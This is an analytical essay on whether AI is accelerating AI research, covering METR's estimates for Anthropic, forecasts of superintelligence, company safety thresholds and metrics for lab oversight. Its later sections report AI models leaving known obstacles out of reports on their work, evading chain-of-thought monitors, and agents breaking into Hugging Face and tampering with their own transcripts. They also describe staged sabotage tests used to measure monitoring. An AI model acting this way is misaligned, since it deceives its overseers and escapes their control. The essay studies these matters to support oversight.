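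His correction could also be too large. Anthropic presumably did some big training runs before October 2025, and the jumps they caused are part of the old slope. An analyst who removes the latest jump but keeps the earlier ones will underestimate the acceleration. How much this matters depends on how unusual the Mythos run was.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But the reply doesn't weaken Ord's reading of the scores, and it depends on evidence readers can't see. Readers who rely only on the public evidence have good reason to prefer a figure nearer 1.4, which is still within the range that wouldn't surprise METR.

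### Catching up with the frontier

METR's own estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, and METR suggests two explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or Anthropic may have been behind its rivals, so that part of the recent rise is catching up. A company that is behind can move quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. The second is that rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate the models' ability and Anthropic's own history is the better guide.

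If Anthropic was catching up, growth in the industry's best score should have sped up much less than growth in Anthropic's own. Epoch AI's index fits this. It put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster than Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

One company's progress can accelerate while the frontier advances at a steady pace. If the leader scores 150 and gains 14 points a year while a rival at 143 gains 21, both will be at 164 after a year, and a chart of the best score will show no change in pace. The frontier speeds up only if the rival maintains its faster pace after catching up. Epoch's index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it can't yet reflect Anthropic's three internal models. Another year of scores should show fairly clearly whether Anthropic was catching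 up.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. His change of mind is mildly reassuring, but no one can tell from public data how the unreleased models performed or why they improved.

Combining companies' revenue can also show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Revenue is a poor measure of research progress anyway, because it also depends on prices and sales.

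### Tasks with a right answer

The AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" ones that are harder to define. As with time horizons, this would be because developers can train models directly on whatever they can grade automatically. AI agents can also run and refine that training with little help, so automated research might speed up gradable abilities first. In METR's later tests, models were weaker at judgement than at coding, which makes the worry more serious.

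The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had been open for decades. A benchmark of questions with known answers cannot distinguish a model that can answer all of them from one that can also prove something new. METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and it sees signs that some rates of growth have recently risen further.

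So the bias could be in either direction and may differ between fields. A doubling in the pace of progress on the AECI is good evidence about programming and similar work, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at deciding which experiments to run.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A few weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published a measure of pace that uses no benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss that pretraining reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over a text of N tokens:

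log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

Lower values mean better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct token is about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 45% for a model at 0.8. Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in what models can do. For instance, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and major results began after it switched to a model at about 0.76.

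Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a broken line to OpenAI's data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

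The ratio is large partly because the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over much of that period, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to three hours, so OpenAI's models were improving greatly by other means, such as training them to reason. Log-perplexity missed most of this improvement because it covers only pretraining. The figure of 7.1 therefore does not show a sevenfold acceleration in AI capability, and it is not comparable to METR's estimate of two for Anthropic, which measures something different.

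Ord has raised the possibility that the break comes partly from the measurement. One possible cause is a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's log-perplexity on a 250-token passage is 1.0, for a total of 250. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 300 shorter tokens and the total stays at 250, log-perplexity drops to 0.83, although the model predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this problem and let companies with different tokenizers compare their results. A change in training data could have a similar effect, since a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else.

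In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR, by contrast, ruled out faster growth in compute at Anthropic and attributed most of that company's acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be right, because the two companies may have sped up for different reasons. But the frontier in Epoch's index, which includes OpenAI's released models, was still only slightly above its earlier trend in September, seven months after the break in OpenAI's loss.

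## What forecasters infer about the next few years

Ord reads the pace of progress at Anthropic as 1.4 times the old pace, and METR reads it as 2 times. If the pace held steady, eight years' worth of past progress would take about 5.7 years at Ord's rate and four at METR's. METR left open the possibility that the speed-up itself keeps growing, and 80,000 Hours spells out what could follow. If the first two years' worth of progress takes 12 months and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, then 1.5), all eight years' worth fits into less than two years.

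One year of scores is too short to show reliably whether the pace of progress rose during that year. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, which fits either a constant pace of 2 or a pace that climbed evenly from 1 to 3. If the pace was constant and remains so, the next eight years' worth of progress will take four years. If it was climbing and keeps climbing by 2 each year, the same progress will take 1.7 years. Forecasters who accept the same measurement can therefore disagree widely about 2028.

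### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment, a day after METR published it. She was writing on her own behalf and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

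Cotra reasons that software had to supply all of the acceleration, since faster growth in training compute did not cause it. For total progress to double, software now has to improve three times as fast if it used to account for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two-thirds. She uses a factor of two to three to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up. She then gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. A faster laboratory also uses up its easy ideas sooner, so it needs ever more labour to hold its new pace. She puts the present uplift at perhaps tenfold, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

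She uses "tenfold" to mean that the same people get ten working days for each day that passes in the rest of the world, not that there are ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That conclusion depends on the speedup continuing and on a simple extrapolation that may not hold. The halving sequence gives a similar date. If the year METR measured was the 12-month step, the remaining six years' worth of progress would take ten and a half months and end in September 2027.

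Cotra notes that her tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported. But the agreement depends on the weight she gives to labour, an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, a two- to threefold gain in software progress would require 10 to 39 times as much labour.

Anthropic's automation index suggests a lower uplift. This estimate treats the index's August percentages as shares of working time and assumes that the quarter of the work Claude led took people no time. If the two-thirds that people directed closely went five times as fast, and the remaining 8% or so did not speed up, researchers would get through their work 4.7 times as fast. October's models were better than August's, but a tenfold uplift would still require people to finish their own part of the work in a tenth of the time that all of it once took.

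### Forecasters who changed their minds

Anthropic predicted that by early 2027 AI would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used to expect slower progress. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he wrote that AI this capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He shortened his forecasts in 2026, explaining in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that two successive generations of coding models had each exceeded his expectations.

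Even so, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. After METR's assessment, he said that he had been seriously wrong and that superintelligence within one to two years now seemed much more likely to him. 80,000 Hours also reports that Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

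Paul Christiano gave similar odds in November. He was speaking for himself, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary that, on the current trajectory, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

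Patel makes the same comparison. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks both fields contain many easy discoveries that a persistent enough system could make. Models could not add reliably in 2023, but they have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The analogy is good for parts of AI research such as kernel optimisation, where a program can check each attempt using little compute. It is weaker for a new training method, because testing one uses scarce chips and a good result in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

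The AI Futures Project changed its dates the most explicitly. This group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI is now speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast two milestones:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.
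- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* could automate all white-collar work. The authors put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Eli Lifland's median forecast for the first milestone had been around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

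Such forecasts shift partly because forecasters change their minds about what a milestone requires. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the AI Futures Project, this was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon such a coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

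In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these updates but thinks some people are going too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He adds that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

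The agreement among these forecasts is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they are far from independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest source of evidence, and Greenblatt also changed his mind because of it. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo for helping with her post. If Anthropic's true acceleration turned out to be 1.4, most of this group would have to lengthen their forecasts.

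### Extending the trend lines

Other forecasts extend a measured trend instead of modeling the economics of feedback. In August 2025, METR observed in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that, if trends held, agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". In September 2026, Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolated that AI might automate such projects by mid-2028. They based this on METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024.

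The forecast depends heavily on which of those two rates is used. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, the lowest value consistent with METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, and assumes a 40-hour week.

| Doubling time | 50% time horizon by mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 4 years of work |
| 4 months | about 10 months |
| 7 months | about 6 weeks |

Chan and colleagues expect tasks of "several months", which is cautious if the recent trend continues and bold if the older one returns.

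OpenAI's data on the tasks its researchers actually delegate point to a much later date. The curve fitted to its success rates gave a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. If that continues, agents will reach roughly 38 hours, or one working week, by mid-2028. Anthropic had expected week-long tasks in 2027 if its own trend held, according to The Decoder. Naam complains that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks that would take people years as early as 2027, and he wants forecasters to use workplace data now that some exist. He is right that these data are closer to what the forecasts are about, but they cover only a few months.

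Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation index instead. Mowshowitz quotes his result that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might plausibly be near full automation by year-end. But very different curves can fit two points. A straight line through the index's values for February and August 2026 reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve passes 90% a year earlier. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being much harder to automate than the first.

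### How much stronger the loop would have to be

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

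The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar shortfall if labour counts for only 30% of research. The fourfold productivity gain that staff reported over 16 index points would then raise research output by a factor of 1.5, but the loop needed a factor of ten. Because these gains multiply, they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 1.5 is a little under a fifth of a factor of ten.

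The loop is much stronger on Cotra's numbers. If labour has half the weight, a tenfold uplift in labour multiplies research output by 3.2. The logarithm of 3.2 is half that of 10, so the loop would need to become twice as strong to reach the threshold, rather than five to ten times as strong. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's higher estimate, a gain of about threefold would be enough, and the loop would already be at the threshold. Both results slightly overstate the loop's strength, because the internal models behind the tenfold figure are stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain was spread over more than 16 points.

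Even with a tenfold uplift, acceleration compounds only if software improves enough in response to the extra effort (r well above 1 while people still do part of the work) or growing revenue buys more chips. Cotra's one-year extrapolation assumes that acceleration will compound. Naam's estimate assumes an uplift well below hers.

According to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam had other reasons for doubt: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research, further progress would need exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. METR's assessment has since weakened the point about acceleration, at least for Anthropic. Smith cautions that judging how much of the assessment to believe takes a lot of guesswork, because METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own index.

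Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ho and Whitfill also estimate that ideas are getting harder to find, but their central values of r are still above 1 before the correction for compute.

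Forecasters can also admit that they don't know how strong the feedback will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance in June 2026 that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. Nobody has seen how research progresses when AI talent is abundant and compute is scarce, so in his view self-improvement could fizzle out completely or "go vertical". His 18-year range expresses that uncertainty better than his median does, since AI would probably reach that level well before 2034 if feedback is strong and perhaps well after if it is weak.

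### Three scenarios and what 2027 could show

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures, according to a summary in The Decoder. In the first, the trend stalls because exponential growth flattens into an S-curve or because energy and chips run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. In the second, AI makes research ever more efficient, but people still control its direction. A company of 100 people can then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. In the third, AI designs its own successors, and only compute limits the pace.

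The second and third scenarios differ mostly in whether AI has what Anthropic calls "research taste", the ability to pick the right problems and notice dead ends early. The company says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it. But most progress between rare breakthroughs is incremental, so Anthropic expects acceleration to compound even if people still make the few decisions that require taste.

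New scores on Anthropic's index, including those of unreleased models, could begin to show within months which of these futures is under way. The table shows how many years' worth of past progress each pace would add after October 2026.

| Pace after October 2026 | By April 2027 | By July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | 0.5 years | 0.75 years |
| Steady 1.4 times | 0.7 years | 1.05 years |
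| Steady 2 times | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Two years' worth in 6 months, then in 3 | 2 years | 4 years |

If progress returned to the old pace while the use of agents kept growing, that would favour the first scenario. It would mean that extra AI labour had stopped helping, or that the past year's gains had come from something else, such as a single large training run. Half a year of scores would not be enough to reliably distinguish 1.4 from 2, because METR's estimate from a full year had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It could be enough to show whether the steps were halving, because halving would bring twice as much progress by April as a steady doubling, and well over twice as much by July. For the steps to halve, laboratories would also have to shorten or avoid their three-month training runs.

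Faster progress alone would not show whether the second or third scenario was occurring, because people might still be choosing the research directions. The second would gain support if researchers still credited people with the main ideas behind new models and Anthropic's index still showed no area in which AI identified the problem and completed the work alone. The third would gain support if the share of such areas rose well above zero and the resulting models were at least as good as those from projects directed by people.

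AI progress could also be slow in 2027 because companies choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assume in their short forecasts that no such slowdown happens. If companies do slow down, lower scores would be evidence against those forecasts only to the extent that progress slowed by more than the missing training runs and agent hours could explain.

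## Company thresholds and public access to the evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined thresholds, levels of research automation or acceleration at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it was releasing had reached one of its thresholds, and Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own. The two statements are hard to compare because each company measures something different.

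### Three companies' definitions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, two conditions must hold. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input. According to 80,000 Hours, by the time the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have security that could stop even the best-resourced hackers from stealing its models, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

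OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

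The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. The company would reach the first when the use of AI led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the framework did not quantify "substantially". It would reach the second when an AI system could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

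| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace of overall progress, at 2 times | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Security against the strongest hackers, monitoring of internal development |
| OpenAI, High | Help that each researcher gets | Researchers' work in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
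| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a pace of 5 times for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress, "substantially" faster | Historical rates | Stronger security against theft |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether AI can replace any research team | Cost of the human team | Stronger security still |

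### How the same facts can pass one threshold and fail another

Suppose AI gives every researcher at a laboratory the equivalent of one good engineer, doubling the labour available for research. With the labour exponent of 0.3 from the earlier Cobb–Douglas example, research would go about 1.23 times as fast. The laboratory would have reached OpenAI's High threshold but would still be far from Anthropic's. With the same exponent, doubling the speed of research would require about ten times the original labour.

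A laboratory could also automate all its research teams without speeding up its progress. If the AI systems cost as much as the people they replaced and did the same amount of work, the laboratory would meet Google DeepMind's definition of automation but not Anthropic's, because its models would improve no faster than before.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of quantity. Suppose a company's index score rose by 8 points a year in 2022 and 2023 and by 12 points in 2024, and now rises by 20 points a year. The current pace is more than double the average for those three years, but only 1.67 times the fastest. Anthropic's definition uses the fastest rate, provided the company sustained it, so this company would not have doubled its pace if one year counts as sustained.

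The two thresholds also differ in timing. Anthropic can reach its threshold when it expects the pace of progress to double, before that happens. OpenAI's fivefold test requires several months of actual results, by which time its models would have helped produce as much progress as used to take most of a year or more. An early threshold gives more time to prepare, but it depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can hardly check.

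### Anthropic's threshold, February to November 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new version of its policy in February 2026. The report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

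METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The second version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes into account the changes that Anthropic planned to make, but still judges the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate. That conclusion was probably right, but the same argument could have led to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

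Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in mid-August and covered February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. When strong models all score near the maximum, a test can no longer show that any of them is below a danger level, so the assessment has to rely more on measures of pace.

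Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster. The company said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2. The data also could not show whether the true value was above or below 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 figure was about as uncertain, there was nearly an even chance that the true value was already above 2.

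The August report also contained a sign that the index might understate what mattered for research. It described Model 2, an unreleased system Anthropic intended only for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2 scored just 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored far above Claude Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the broad range of skills that a public model needs. If so, a company could greatly improve the system that does its research while barely raising the score it uses to decide whether research has sped up.

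In September, Anthropic published a system card, a document about risks and tests, with Claude Opus 5.5. In it, the company put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, whereas its August statement had given an upper limit. Together, the two statements left a range of 1.5 to 2 for the summer, but the September statement alone did not rule out a figure above the threshold.

The next disclosure came from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires for such a sale. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a 2 November amendment that filled in most of the missing financial figures. Cotra reported on 6 November that Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

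UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays an account by TechCrunch, adds that the warning was about future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration right away and might fail to do so again. This weakens any threshold that depends on the company noticing the acceleration. If Anthropic takes three months to recognise that its pace has doubled, it will have made as much progress as it used to make in six months, without the safeguards it had promised.

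Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a registration statement, which gives it a strong reason not to hide a risk. It has much less reason not to exaggerate one, because a warning about something that never happens rarely leads to a lawsuit. The phrase "may imminently meet" is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't measure how close the threshold was.

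METR published its assessment three days after the November amendment, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that the pace had about doubled. The second condition requires only that AI plausibly caused the acceleration, and METR's guess that AI caused 80% of it easily meets that requirement. If the policy had required AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic would not have met it on METR's numbers, because AI alone was multiplying the pace by only about 1.67.

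The first condition is less certain. It concerns overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR also compared the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which may not match the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Ord's figure of 1.4 would also put Anthropic well below the threshold. But Anthropic can meet the condition by expecting the pace to double, so it did not need to be certain that it already had. A company that had measured a factor of nearly 2 in the summer, and whose newer models were stronger, would have struggled to justify expecting less.

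80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic later said it had crossed its threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic made this statement in what was then its latest filing, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. 80,000 Hours gives no date for the filing, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended its registration again on 10 November. The claim that Anthropic had crossed its threshold fits METR's findings, but it rests on a single second-hand account, while several accounts support "may imminently meet".

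Crossing the threshold does not by itself show whether the promised safeguards are in place. Anthropic also told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models on its own, without people overseeing or understanding the process. UA.News reports that the company was considering a policy change that would keep such development under human control. Such a rule would restrict how Anthropic uses its models, which a threshold for the pace of progress does not do directly.

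### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 18 November. In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra "our first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement". OpenAI found that Sol did not reach that level. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports the same rating for Astra.

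The phrase "externally released" leaves open whether an internal model got there earlier. If one did, outsiders may have heard about it months late.

The rating is plausible. In OpenAI's internal poll, nearly every researcher preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer paired with a 2024 model, which is almost exactly the comparison in the High definition. However, the poll measured preference rather than the impact that the threshold concerns, and the model may not have been the one OpenAI released.

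The rating requires only the equivalent of a useful assistant for every researcher, which is a much lower bar than doubled progress. It does not mean that OpenAI was progressing faster than Anthropic, or that its overall pace had changed. OpenAI's Critical threshold would require a pace five times that of 2024, well above even METR's upper figure of 3 for Anthropic.

OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and improved its internal security against both human misuse and misaligned behaviour by the model. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the High rating but doubted that its measures would be enough when it mattered most. The system card gives some grounds for this doubt. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in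 some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Monitors that saw both the notes and the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### How much oversight research needs, and how much it gets

None of these thresholds measures whether people still know what is happening in their own laboratory. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper whose lead author works at the research organisation GovAI, treats this as a separate quantity and proposes 14 metrics to track automation, progress and oversight together.

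The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves. Oversight capacity is how much oversight a laboratory could provide with its experts, time and tools. Capacity can go unused if staff are negligent or managers decide that a review costs too much.

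A laboratory can review a larger share of its risky changes while leaving more of them unreviewed. Suppose its agents make 300 changes a week that are risky enough to need careful review. Staff have time to review 250 but, because of a deadline, review only 150, which leaves 150 unreviewed. A year later, the agents make 1,200 risky changes a week. With the help of an automated reviewer, the laboratory could review 1,000 and does review 900. The share reviewed has risen from 50% to 75%, but the number left unreviewed has doubled to 300. If the company published only the percentage, it would seem to have improved.

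Automation could also narrow the gap. If AI does the routine work, people have more time for checking. Agents also leave logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can monitor an agent's every action, which would be unacceptable with an employee, though doing so is expensive. But researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, and staff with free time may spend it on making the models more capable, which creates more to oversee.

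The most direct way to measure the gap is to review finished work. A laboratory would record how closely people checked each piece of AI-generated code or analysis, and later count how many pieces were defective at each level of checking. If 2% of closely checked changes and 6% of lightly checked ones had defects, closer checking might seem to cut the defect rate by two-thirds, but the difference could also arise because staff closely checked the simple changes, which they understood. A laboratory could avoid this problem by choosing changes for close review at random. GovAI's paper describes this metric as the most laborious of its oversight metrics, because someone has to label every output and trace its faults.

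Another metric counts *subversion incidents*, in which an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its misbehaviour. A company can count only the attempts it notices, so a low number may mean good behaviour or poor detection. A further metric in the paper helps to tell these apart. Testers instruct a model to sabotage work in a copy of the laboratory's systems and record how often the usual monitoring catches it.

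If a laboratory notices 12 incidents in a year and its monitoring catches 60% of staged attempts, it has probably had about 20. If it notices 12 again the next year but catches only 30% of staged attempts, the likely number is about 40, twice as many for the same count. This calculation assumes that models hide real attempts about as well as staged ones. The paper warns that a model told to misbehave may do things it would never do unprompted, so the result is a rough correction at best. But OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades some monitoring better than its predecessor makes a raw count even less informative.

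There is no agreed definition of an incident yet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This looks like a clear case of hiding misbehaviour, but it happened during a cybersecurity test, and the metric covers real research. A company that wanted a low count could exclude everything that happened in testing, even though testing is much of a laboratory's work.

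Three other metrics would show where people have handed over control:

- *AI in high-stakes decisions*: a survey of how far AI influenced choices such as which research to pursue, which training runs to start and which models to release.
- *Permission lists*: a record of which actions AI systems may take with human approval, with later review or with neither.
- *Researchers' time*: software that measures how people divide their hours, including how many they spend on oversight.

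The permission lists would be especially useful to outsiders because they do not depend on anyone's impressions. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering at the bottom to directing a whole programme at the top, which suggests how to read the lists. Letting AI restart a crashed job means little, but letting it decide which projects get chips would mean that it had taken over part of the research leadership. However, a list shows only what the rules allow. A requirement for human approval changes nothing if people approve every request without reading it, so a reader would also want to know how much time they spend on each one.

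The remaining metrics mostly concern the extent of automation, such as the number of human researchers and how a company divides its compute. These take little effort to collect but are easy to misread. GovAI's paper suggests that compute will take a growing share of research spending as AI replaces labour. But the companies in Whitfill and Wu's study already spent a growing share on compute between 2014 and 2024, when AI did very little of their research, so the share could keep rising for reasons unrelated to automation. If a company moved compute from experiments to running internal agents, that would be more specific evidence of automation.

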